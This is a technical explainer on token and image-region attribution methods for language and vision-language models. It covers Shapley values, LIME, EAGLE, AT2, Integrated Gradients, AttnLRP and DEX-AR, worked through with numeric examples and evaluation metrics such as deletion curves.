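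A plausible replacement also changes what the score means. If RoBERTa replaces "burgers" with "hot dogs", "fries" stays likely, so "burgers" looks unimportant. The score now measures how much the word matters compared with other words that could have stood there, whereas using a blank measures the effect of having no word there.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, make this comparison exact by averaging over every possible replacement *t*, weighted by its probability given the rest of the prompt:

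A = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σₜ P(response | prompt with *t*) × P(*t* | rest of prompt) ]

Suppose the gap in the burger prompt could hold "burgers" (30%), "pizza" (30%) or "salad" (40%), and that the probability of "fries" following is 0.18, 0.04 and 0.01 respectively. The weighted average is 0.07, so "burgers" scores log(0.18/0.07) = 0.94. Its AtMan score was about 12.5.

The average always includes the original word, which limits how high the score can go. A word whose probability is *q* given the rest of the prompt can't score above −log *q*. The limit is 1.20 for "burgers" in this example, and 0.11 for a word with a probability of 90%. The second half of a familiar name is easy to guess from the rest of the prompt, so it will look unimportant however much the model uses it.

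### Shapley values and redundant evidence

Redundancy is a problem whatever filler is used. Suppose an employment contract states the hourly wage in two clauses, and the model answers correctly with probability 0.9 if the input contains at least one of them and 0.1 if it contains neither. Removing either clause alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives both clauses a score of zero.

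Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. One adds the tokens to an empty input one by one, notes how much each raises the probability when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. For *n* tokens, with v(S) as the probability when only the set S is present, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of tokens that doesn't contain *i*. With two clauses there are only two orders. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, B gets the 0.8 and A gets nothing. Each clause therefore averages 0.4, and the two scores add up to the full effect of 0.8.

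Now suppose that one clause gives the monthly salary and the other the monthly hours, so that the model needs both:

| | Either clause suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither clause | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with one clause | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with both clauses | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out score of each clause | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each clause | 0.4 | 0.4 |

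The Shapley values are the same in both contracts, so a user can't tell from them whether deleting one clause would be harmless. Leave-one-out scores do show this, but they add up to 0 in one contract and 1.6 in the other, when the true combined effect is 0.8. Computing both measures is often worthwhile.

The exact calculation needs a result for every subset of tokens, which means about a million runs for 20 tokens. Practical methods such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of subsets. They still have to replace the removed tokens with something, and inputs that keep only a few of the original tokens are very unnatural.

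### LIME

LIME also removes random groups of tokens, but it summarises the results with a linear equation:

predicted output = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if token *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME fits the coefficients to the model's outputs on the sampled inputs, usually giving more weight to samples close to the original. The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution of token *i*. In the contract with two equivalent clauses, giving equal weight to all four combinations of present and missing clauses yields a coefficient of 0.4 for each clause, the same as its Shapley value.

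The agreement breaks down with more redundancy. Suppose ten clauses each state the wage and the samples drop each clause with a probability of one half. A clause matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one sample out of 512. Its coefficient is 0.8/512, or about 0.0016, compared with a Shapley value of 0.08. Similarly, if a panda covers 70 image tokens, randomly removing half the tokens would almost never hide the whole animal. Removing larger units, such as sentences or image regions, reduces this problem.

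LIME is also sensitive to the filler. Jain and colleagues computed explanations for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and found that the most important regions agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would. Covering the top-ranked regions changed the prediction no sooner than covering random ones. With a vision transformer and dropped tokens, covering the regions LIME ranked highest for that model changed the prediction much sooner than covering random ones.

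### EAGLE: searching for the regions that matter

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAGLE, a method for vision-language models. EAGLE looks for a small set of image regions that is enough for the model to produce the chosen words and whose removal makes those words unlikely. It first divides the image into superpixels (64 in the main experiments), which are patches of similar colour that tend to follow the edges of objects.

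Let V be the set of all regions, S a selected subset and y₁, …, yₙ the target tokens. Chen and colleagues define two scores, calling the first one "insight":

sufficiency(S) = Σᵢ P(yᵢ | S, prompt, earlier tokens)

necessity(S) = Σᵢ [1 − P(yᵢ | V without S, prompt, earlier tokens)]

EAGLE adds them to get F(S). Because trying every subset is impractical, it uses a greedy search. It first picks the region with the highest F, then the region that raises F the most when added to the first, and so on until it has ranked them all. Ranking N regions takes N(N + 1)/2 evaluations, or 2,080 for 64 regions, and each evaluation involves both the selected regions and the rest of the image.

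A simple case shows why the search needs both scores. Suppose a panda's face or body alone is enough to give "panda" a probability of 0.9, and the bamboo is irrelevant. With both the face and the body removed, the probability is 0.1.

| Selected regions | Sufficiency | Necessity | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Body | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Bamboo | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Face and bamboo | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
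| Face and body | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The face and body tie for first place. If the search picks the face, sufficiency alone doesn't distinguish the body from the bamboo, because the face already accounts for all 0.9. The body ranks second on necessity, because "panda" becomes unlikely only when both the face and the body are removed. EAGLE's ranking handles redundancy that leave-one-out would miss.

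Converting the ranking to a heat map loses some of this information. According to the pseudocode, the top region starts at zero, and each later region's value is the previous region's value minus the amount by which the later region raised F. The body raised F by 0.8, so its value is −0.8. The bamboo didn't raise F, so its value is also −0.8. The map would show the two as equally unimportant, so the ranking and the gains are a better guide to redundant evidence.

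Chen and colleagues found that EAGLE scored better than gradient-based methods and used less memory but more time. They also used it to explain false answers about objects. When InternVL3.5 wrongly answered that a picture contained no spoon, they computed the attribution for "Yes" and found that the head of a fork, which partly covered the spoon, was preventing that answer. After they removed the fork's head, the model recognised the spoon. This kind of diagnosis requires knowing that the original answer was wrong.

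### Measuring reliance on the image

A vision-language model may write "green" before "grass" because the grass in the picture is green or because grass usually is. EAGLE estimates how much each word depends on the picture from the probabilities that the word gets as the search reveals more regions. If p_r is the probability with the top *r* regions visible, the influence of the image is

I = Σ_r (p_r − smallest p)

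A word that follows from grammar or habit should keep roughly the same probability as regions of the image appear, and so score near zero. Chen and colleagues prefer tracking the probability this way to comparing the full image with no image, because the probability can rise and then fall, and that comparison would miss the rise.

The formula can miss a word's dependence on the image because the sum starts with one visible region and never includes the blank image. Suppose the top region alone raises a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability then stays there. Every p_r equals 0.9, so the score is zero, as if the word came purely from language habits. Including the blank image would fix this.

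The supplement also gives a different formula, which adds up how far each probability falls below the largest one. For four steps with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the formula in the main text gives 2.4 and the one in the supplement gives 0.8. For 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, they give 0.8 and 2.4. Both formulas give zero to a word whose probability never changes, but they can rank two words that depend on the image in opposite orders, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

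### AT2: learning to predict the effect of removal

All of these methods need new perturbations for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) proposed AT2 in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. It runs perturbations only during training, then predicts their effects from attention weights. They noticed that some heads attend to the relevant facts much more than others do. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended mostly to the three distances in the text, while others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

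AT2 gives each head a coefficient θ. For a source *s*, which may be a token or a sentence, let a_h(s) be the total attention that head *h* pays to *s*, averaged over the steps that generate the target. The attribution is

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h a_h(s)

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 altered versions of each, hiding each source with a probability of one half. They then adjusted θ to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the visible sources and the log-odds of the model's original answer. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. An attention mask hides the sources, which stay in the prompt, so AT2 learns to predict the results of attention knockout.

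The tests covered summaries and questions about documents with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On 400 examples from each of six datasets, the researchers measured how much less likely the answer became without the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing random sources. AT2 did better than gradients and plain averages of attention weights on both measures. It roughly matched LIME-style equations fitted separately to each answer using many removals, which need at least 32 forward passes per answer to do as well.

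Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself. Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass. On 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, shortening the prompt to only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the answers.

These results show that attention weights contain more usable information than their average does. But AT2 can't distinguish between possible next words, so "fries" and "salad" would get the same attributions after the burger prompt. This matters less for whole sentences, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used as training targets, because later words depend on earlier ones. Hiding half of the sources at random also makes heavily redundant evidence look unimportant during training, for the same reason as in LIME. The tests included no images.

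### Models behind an interface

Many of the strongest models are available only through a company's interface, which rarely lets users change attention. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to a model's internals from access to its output probabilities or to its text alone. The distinction matters because authors use "black-box" loosely. EAGLE, for instance, needs no gradients or activations, but it does need probabilities.

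| Access required | Methods |
|---|---|
| Control over attention or value vectors | AtMan, attention knockout, Value Zeroing |
| Internal activations and control over image tokens | Transformer Input Sampling |
| Attention weights, plus attention masks for training | AT2 |
| Probability of a chosen answer | Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values, ReAGent, EAGLE |
| Probabilities of the prompt's own tokens as well | Averaging over all replacements |
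| Generated text only | Versions of leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values that compare texts |

After a change to the prompt, the model may write a different answer. Probabilities for the newly generated tokens aren't enough in that case, because the interface has to score the original answer. Shilpika and colleagues note that the probabilities they need are easy to get from a model that runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

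With text alone, the effect must be estimated from samples, and small effects are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Suppose the correct wage appears in 90% of answers when the input includes a clause and 80% when it doesn't. With 20 samples of each, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, larger than the effect itself. With 500 samples of each, it is about 2 points. Sampling also can't distinguish an answer with a probability of one in a million from one with a probability of one in ten thousand, although their losses differ by 4.6.

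*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a statistical test. The method swaps a token for others with nearby word vectors, collects several answers to the original and altered prompts, and represents each answer's meaning as a vector. The token's score is twice the average distance between an original and an altered answer, minus the average distance among the original answers and the average distance among the altered ones. This subtraction keeps random variation from looking like an effect. In a request for legal advice, a high score for the person's name would be a warning sign.

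Such a score describes all the model's answers to a prompt rather than a single answer. It also measures sensitivity to a small change of wording, so replacing "burgers" with "hamburgers" may change nothing even if the answer depends entirely on Ben's taste for burgers. Rauba and colleagues support the method with illustrative examples and checks of its settings, but do not compare it with other methods on a benchmark.

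Longer units make attribution more practical when every run costs money. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended LIME and SHAP to summaries and answers based on long documents, scoring parts of each document. Rezaee and colleagues' text-only version of LIME removes whole sentences, has the model write a new response and measures how much of the original response is lost. This took 1,000 queries for each prompt of about 15 sentences.

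An alternative is to train a small network on a model's past prompts and responses. A scoring network first learns to tell real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. It is then used to train a second network to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given sentence of the response. Training takes 20,000 queries and explanations take no more after that, so the method uses fewer total queries than LIME after 20 prompts.

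To compare the methods, Rezaee and colleagues asked models to write biographies from lists of facts. They then kept only the sentences that a method had selected, or removed only those sentences, and had the model write again. The table shows how much better the new text supported the original sentence in the first case than in the second, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Selection method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
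|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Matching words | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Trained network | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.13 | 0.25 |

On Llama, LIME with access to probabilities scored 0.15, while leave-one-out on sentences, which works from text alone, scored 0.12, a surprisingly small difference in this test. Asking the model which sentences it had used gave the best result in the table on Gemma, but on Llama it was barely better than matching words.

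The trained network learns which sentences belong together, so it may select one that the model didn't use. If a prompt contains a fact the model had already learned, the network may select it because it fits the response, even though the model would have written the same sentence without it. Both models in the table have public weights, though the researchers treated them as closed. For GPT-4o-mini, which is actually closed, they checked how often the network's choice of important sentences matched other language models' choices, but didn't remove the sentences to see whether the answers changed.

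## How do gradient-based methods answer the same question?

Gradient-based methods leave every token in place and derive attributions from the gradients computed in a backward pass. They need access to the model's weights, so they can't explain a model available only through a company's API.

Most of these methods explain the target token's logit, the number the model computes for it before the final softmax. A higher logit makes the token more likely if the other logits stay the same. A positive attribution therefore means an input token supports the answer, as it does with AtMan.

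### Input × Gradient

Each entry of a token's embedding has its own slope. Input × Gradient multiplies every entry by its slope and adds up the results:

attribution of token *i* = xᵢ · ∂z/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding and z is the logit. The result estimates how far the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stayed constant as it shrank. The estimate is exact for a linear model. For example, if z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the inputs are 2 and 1, the attributions are 6 and −2, which add up to the logit of 4.

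The assumption fails when a function levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so Input × Gradient gives x no credit, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

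Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also criticise linear approximations, and add the Hessian, which measures how quickly the slopes change. Curvature alone doesn't solve this problem, because f is straight around x = 2. It helps only a little with the smoother loss from earlier, L = log(1 + e^(−10s)), where the slope and curvature together predict an increase of 0.0027 instead of the actual 0.69. HETA also masks a token and measures how much information the model loses, which could reveal such cases, but this part of the method is a perturbation.

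### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues propose averaging the slopes along a path instead. The path starts at a baseline x′ that represents missing information, such as a black image or embeddings of zero, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. At four evenly spaced points on it, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the slopes are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

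The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, apart from the error of using a limited number of points. This property, called completeness, helps with redundant evidence. In the earlier example with ten redundant tokens, removing any one barely changed the loss, but Integrated Gradients attributes to each token a loss reduction of 0.069, a tenth of the total effect.

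Integrated gradients can give no credit to an input that the model needs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. The first input is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline, so it gets all the credit, although setting the second to 0 would also reduce the output to 0. Shapley values would give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

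The straight line is provably the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs don't make the method free of assumptions, because the proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. An input that equals its baseline gets an attribution of zero whatever its role, so with a black image as the baseline, the black pixels of a panda's ear get none. The path from the baseline to the input also passes through unnatural inputs, since an embedding halfway between zero and "burgers" isn't the embedding of any word.

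### Noise in deep networks

Gradients in a deep network can vary erratically between nearly identical inputs. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that they increasingly resemble white noise as a network gets deeper, and that skip connections greatly reduce this. The analysis covers only untrained networks.

Noise is still a problem in practice, even though transformers have skip connections. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attributions pick out the subject that determines if a verb is singular or plural. Input × Gradient produced very noisy maps, and on Llama models it found the subject only slightly more often than random scores did.

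One remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but Achtibat and colleagues found that neither method solved the problem in large transformers. Both methods also have settings that users must choose, such as the amount of noise in SmoothGrad or the baseline in Integrated Gradients, and Arras and colleagues point out that users normally have no correct answer to tune these settings against.

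### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, start from attention weights, which are the same for every possible next word, and use gradients to make them specific to one output. They multiply each weight by the slope of the target's logit with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

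Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

A is a head's matrix of attention weights, ∇A contains the slopes, ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero.

Like rollout, the method then combines the layers to trace information back to the input. It starts with the identity matrix R and updates it at each layer:

R ← R + ĀR

The attributions are in the row of R for the position that predicts the target. Suppose that in layer 1 the entry of Ā from an image token to a question token is 0.5. In layer 2, the entries to the predicting position are 0.4 from the question token and 0.1 from the image token. The direct route contributes 0.1 to the image token's attribution, and the route through the question token contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The total is 0.3.

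This calculation counts some effects twice. The slopes in layer 1 already reflect what later layers do with the information, and the update multiplies them by the later layers' slopes again. The ranking can therefore depend on the units of the output. Doubling the logit doubles every slope, so the direct route's contribution doubles to 0.2, while the indirect route's contribution, which multiplies two slopes, quadruples to 0.8. The image token's attribution rises from 0.3 to 1.0, while that of another token with only a direct route rises from 0.35 to 0.70. The two tokens switch places in the ranking even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

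For models that process images and text in separate transformers, Chefer and colleagues keep additional matrices for the influence of each kind of token on the other. These start at zero because neither kind of token contains information about the other before the first cross-attention layer. A vision-language model that processes image and text tokens in a single sequence needs only one matrix. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) adapts the approach to such models by computing the gradients from the loss on selected output tokens.

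The method can't show evidence against an output, because it sets every negative product to zero before averaging. It can also make such evidence look like support. Suppose one head gives a token a weight of 0.6 with a slope of 2, and another gives it a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −3. The products are 1.2 and −1.5, so on balance the token counts against the output. But the method replaces the −1.5 with 0, which makes the average +0.6. Reversing the signs of the slopes would produce a separate map of opposing evidence, but subtracting one map from the other wouldn't generally give the net effect, because the method also multiplies the positive parts across layers.

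### AttnLRP: passing relevance back through the model

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit among the model's inputs. It starts with the value of the logit at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each number in the layer below a share called its relevance. Ideally the total stays the same throughout:

total relevance in layer *l* − 1 = total relevance in layer *l* = logit

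In a linear layer, LRP gives each input a share of the output's relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to an output whose value and relevance are both 4, they get relevances of 6 and −2. Unlike Chefer and colleagues' method, LRP keeps the negative share.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends this to the nonlinear parts of a transformer. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance back unchanged. This helps where the function levels off. For example, tanh is almost flat at 5, where its output is 0.9999. Input × Gradient assigns the input only 0.0009, while AttnLRP's rule assigns it the full 0.9999. But the rule still assigns nothing to x for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, because the ReLU outputs 0 and the whole result comes from the constant 1.

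**Products.** Attention multiplies weights by values, and both factors are needed for the result. AttnLRP first divides the output's relevance among the individual products, then gives half of each share to the weight and half to the value:

R(aᵢ) = R(vᵢ) = ½ × (aᵢvᵢ / O) × R(O), where O = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

This formula is for a single number in the output. For whole vectors and matrices, the relevance of each weight or value is the sum of the shares it receives. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the values are 5 and 10, the products are 4 and 2. An output relevance of 6 then gives 2 each to the first token's weight and value, and 1 each to the second token's. Applying the linear rule to both factors separately would give each the full share and double the total to 12. The same formula applies to the product of queries and keys.

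**Softmax.** With hᵢ as the attention scores and aᵢ as the resulting weights, the relevance of a score is

R(hᵢ) = hᵢ × [R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ R(aⱼ)]

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If these weights have relevances of 3, 1 and 0, the scores receive relevances of 0.68, 0.02 and 0. The other 3.3 of the original 4 doesn't reach any score. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden constant, because a softmax produces equal positive weights even when all the scores are zero.

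Arras and colleagues note that this rule is identical to Input × Gradient and doesn't conserve relevance among the inputs. Forcing conservation can give much worse results. Achtibat and colleagues compared softmax rules by asking Llama 2 a question about an article on Mount Everest. Two of the rules conserve total relevance, but they produced values as large as 10¹⁵ and maps that looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

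Transformers normalize vectors, rescaling them to a standard size, before many of their computations. Because doubling a vector before this step leaves the rescaled result almost unchanged, the Input × Gradient scores of its entries add up to nearly zero, however large the logit is. AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as a constant, which preserves the total score across the normalization step.

Arras and colleagues show that all these rules amount to Input × Gradient with a modified backward pass. The model's output doesn't change, and the software only has to treat certain quantities as constants when it computes the slopes:

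| Part of the model | Ordinary backward pass | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Multiplies by the weights | Same |
| Activation function | Uses the slope at the current input | Uses output divided by input |
| Product of two computed numbers | Passes the full slope to each factor | Passes half to each |
| Softmax | Uses the slope | Same |
| Normalization | Includes the effect on the scaling factor | Treats the scaling factor as constant |

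An ordinary gradient depends only on the function a model computes, whereas these rules also depend on the steps used to compute it. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to LRP in general, and AttnLRP's product rule is a simple example. The rule gives *a* and *b* half of the relevance each when the model computes (a × a) × b, but gives *a* three quarters and *b* one quarter when the model computes the same product as a × (a × b).

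The rules above gave clean maps for language models, but Achtibat and colleagues still saw a lot of noise in the maps for vision transformers. For these, they changed the rule for linear layers outside attention to favour contributions with the same sign as the output. Suppose contributions of 10 and −9 sum to an output of 1, which has a relevance of 1. The normal rule assigns relevances of 10 and −9, so large opposing values dominate the map. The modified rule increases positive contributions by a fraction γ before dividing each contribution by the new total. With γ = 0.05, the value they use for most linear layers, the inputs get 10.5/1.5 = 7 and −9/1.5 = −6. A larger γ suppresses more noise but also more of the evidence against the output, and the best value depends on the model and dataset.

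### DEX-AR: one map for each generated word

DEX-AR is designed for vision-language models that generate text. Each time the model generates a token, the method makes a map of the image in four steps:

1. At every layer, take the vector at the position that predicts the token and multiply it by the model's output matrix. This gives intermediate logits, as if the model ended at that layer.
2. Compute the slope of the chosen token's intermediate logit with respect to the attention weights in the same layer.
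3. Keep the slopes for attention from the predicting position to the image tokens, and set negative ones to zero.
4. Add up these slopes over all heads and layers, giving more weight to heads that focus on the image, and rescale the result to a range from 0 to 1.

A head's weight is its largest slope for any image token minus its largest slope for any text token, or zero if the difference is negative. A head with maxima of 0.9 for the image and 0.2 for the text gets a weight of 0.7, while one with 0.3 and 0.8 gets a weight of zero. Bousselham and colleagues use the maximum because an average would favour large objects such as the sky over small ones such as a tennis ball.

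A similar filter combines the maps into one for the whole answer. It compares the largest image slope with the largest text slope across all heads and layers, so tokens that depend mostly on the preceding text get little or no weight. In one answer, the model wrote "suitcase" as two tokens, "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlighted a pile of suitcases, but the filter gave "case" almost no weight because "case" follows easily from "suit".

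Bousselham and colleagues tested DEX-AR's main choices by measuring the overlap between its maps and marked objects (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). For LLaVA-1.5, the overlap was 24.5% when they used only the last layer and kept negative slopes. Removing negative slopes raised it to 33.1%, using all layers raised it to 31.6%, and doing both raised it to 36.3%. This suggests that negative slopes make it harder to locate an object, but without them DEX-AR can't show evidence against a word.

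Unlike Chefer and colleagues' method, DEX-AR doesn't multiply matrices across layers or multiply the slopes by the attention weights. A slope shows how much the logit would rise if a head attended more to a patch, even if the head doesn't currently attend to it. The map can therefore highlight a region that would have helped the model but that it barely used. But DEX-AR leaves out attention sinks in the background because their slopes are small.

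A more serious limitation is that DEX-AR uses only direct attention from the predicting position to the image. The knockout and patching experiments described earlier showed that image information often reaches the answer through the question tokens. For a question about how two objects relate, the decisive patches may have influenced the answer through those tokens, and DEX-AR would miss that influence.

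Some maps highlight the surroundings rather than the object, such as railway tracks for "train" or water and sky for boats. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that the models have learned misleading associations. This is plausible, but a map alone can't show whether the model relies on the tracks or the method has highlighted the wrong area. Covering the tracks and checking whether "train" becomes less likely would help settle this.

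### The choice of target

A gradient explains a single number, so someone has to choose which one. A token can raise the logit of "fries" without making "fries" more likely relative to "salad", because it may raise both logits equally. Arras and colleagues therefore explain the difference between two logits, those of the singular and plural forms of a verb. For Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP, explaining the difference is the same as subtracting one logit's attributions from the other's, but this isn't true of methods that discard negative values during the computation.

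Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, propose two methods that don't require a target word, which is harder to choose when several would fit. Fisher Scope finds the direction in which a small change to the model's final vector would most alter the whole probability distribution, then measures how strongly each input token can push the vector in that direction. Temperature Scope measures how strongly each token can change the vector's length, which controls how confident the prediction is.

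When a Llama model translated Dante's "mondo", it clearly favoured "world", so the choice of target word hardly mattered. For a phrase that can be translated in many ways, choosing one candidate word to explain would be arbitrary, whereas Fisher Scope identified the relevant words of the Italian phrase. However, neither method gives negative scores or can explain why the model preferred one particular word to another.

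Longer answers complicate attribution further. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each generated token as a separate classification with its own attribution. Adding up the attributions for the final answer's tokens, as Achtibat and colleagues do, can miss evidence that the model used earlier, and so can AtMan. A gradient can follow image information through the vectors at earlier positions, but not through the choice of words there, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful gradient.

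Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address this by adding up all routes through the generated text. If W contains the direct attributions between tokens, the total is

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

where W² covers routes with one intermediate token, W³ covers routes with two, and γ (unrelated to the one in AttnLRP) sets how much longer routes count. In one example, an officer's cap supported the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st when Yuan and colleagues followed only the strongest route, and 2nd when they added up all of them. They compute W from attention weights and value vectors, but the same sum could combine gradient-based attributions for each generated token.

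## How can one tell whether an importance score is right?

Nobody knows in advance which tokens a large model relied on, so researchers check attributions indirectly, with two kinds of test. Localization tests compare an attribution with the region or text span that people marked as relevant. Faithfulness tests remove or restore tokens in order of their attributions and check whether the model's output changes accordingly.

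### Why a correct attribution can miss the marked region

If a model recognises trains by the tracks that DEX-AR highlighted, a faithful map gets a low localization score, because the tracks lie outside the region that people marked. An ordinary object detector's maps would get high localization scores without using any information about the model.

Bousselham and colleagues may have found a real case. For a photograph with a person in the background, their map for "person" highlighted a face-like drawing on a motorcycle. If BakLLaVA, the model they were explaining, mistook the drawing for a person, the map is right and its low localization score is misleading. But as with the tracks, a bad method could have produced the same map, so the localization score can't tell us whether the map is right.

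The ambiguity is smaller when a task leaves the model few ways to find the answer. Deiseroth and colleagues chose SQuAD and OpenImages partly because both mostly require a model to retrieve information from the input. A model may still answer a question about a paragraph using general knowledge instead of the paragraph itself.

### Precision and recall without a cut-off

Let xᵢ be the attribution of token *i*, and let yᵢ be 1 if people marked the token and 0 otherwise. The precision and recall that Deiseroth and colleagues use are

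precision = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ

recall = Σ (xᵢ / largest x) yᵢ / Σ yᵢ

Suppose four tokens have scores of (4, 1, 1, 0) and people marked the first two. The marked tokens hold 5 of the 6 points, so precision is 0.83. Dividing their scores by the highest score gives 1 and 0.25, so recall is the average, 0.63. Other scores for the same four tokens show what the formulas reward:

| Scores | Precision | Recall |
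|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1, 0) | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (4, 4, 1, 0) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (4, 1, 1, 8) | 0.36 | 0.31 |

This recall is highest for maps that give every marked token a score close to the maximum, so a map with the same score everywhere gets full recall. If a panda's face mattered four times as much as its body, an attribution that correctly showed this would have lower recall. A single very high score outside the marked region, as in the last row, also lowers the whole map's recall. MAGMA's maps often have spurious marks at the edges, which may partly explain why no method in the OpenImages test reached 20% recall on that model.

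The formulas also assume that no score is negative. Scores of (4, 1, −2, 0) would give a precision of 1.67.

Bousselham and colleagues use the same precision formula but call it the Energy Pointing Game. They also report the overlap between the highlighted and marked regions, which requires a cut-off. They try 20 cut-offs for each map and keep the one with the greatest overlap. In the example, any cut-off between 0 and 1 highlights three tokens, two of them marked, for an overlap of 0.67. Choosing the cut-off by overlap shows each map at its best, but a user who doesn't already know the right region couldn't do this.

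### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes tokens in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and records the probability of the target after each step. If the attribution is faithful, the probability falls quickly. The insertion test restores hidden tokens in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. Each test is summarised by the area under its probability curve, where smaller is better for deletion and larger is better for insertion.

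Suppose an input has four tokens, and we rescale the probability so that it starts at 1 and ends at 0. Deleting the tokens in one order gives 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, with an area under the curve of 0.23. Another order gives 1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, with an area of 0.48, so the first order is more faithful.

Redundant evidence is a reason to run both the insertion and deletion tests. If a contract states the wage in two clauses and an attribution ranks one first and the other last, the attribution does very well on insertion because the answer becomes likely after one step. But it does very badly on deletion because the answer stays likely until the end.

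Details of the calculation can also affect the comparison. Yuan and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute size of their attributions, so a token with a large negative score is removed early, even though removing it should make the answer more likely. This puts methods with negative scores at a disadvantage. They also don't let a deletion curve rise after it has fallen, which reduces noise but hides cases where removing a token helps the model.

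Both curves depend only on the order of the tokens. Yuan and colleagues also test the sizes of the scores, using a version called Magnitude Aligned Scoring. If four tokens have scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0, removing the first leaves a third of the total attribution. If the rescaled likelihood also falls to a third, there is no penalty. If it falls only to 0.9, the test adds the gap of 0.57 to the deletion curve, which is capped at 1.

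### Testing a model that writes text

The usual faithfulness tests come from image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests are invalid for vision-language models, which may write something different whenever part of the image is missing. The word under study may disappear, or the words around it may change, leaving no common target whose confidence can be compared. The researchers also object to the amount of computation needed to rerun the model for every token and every fraction of the image.

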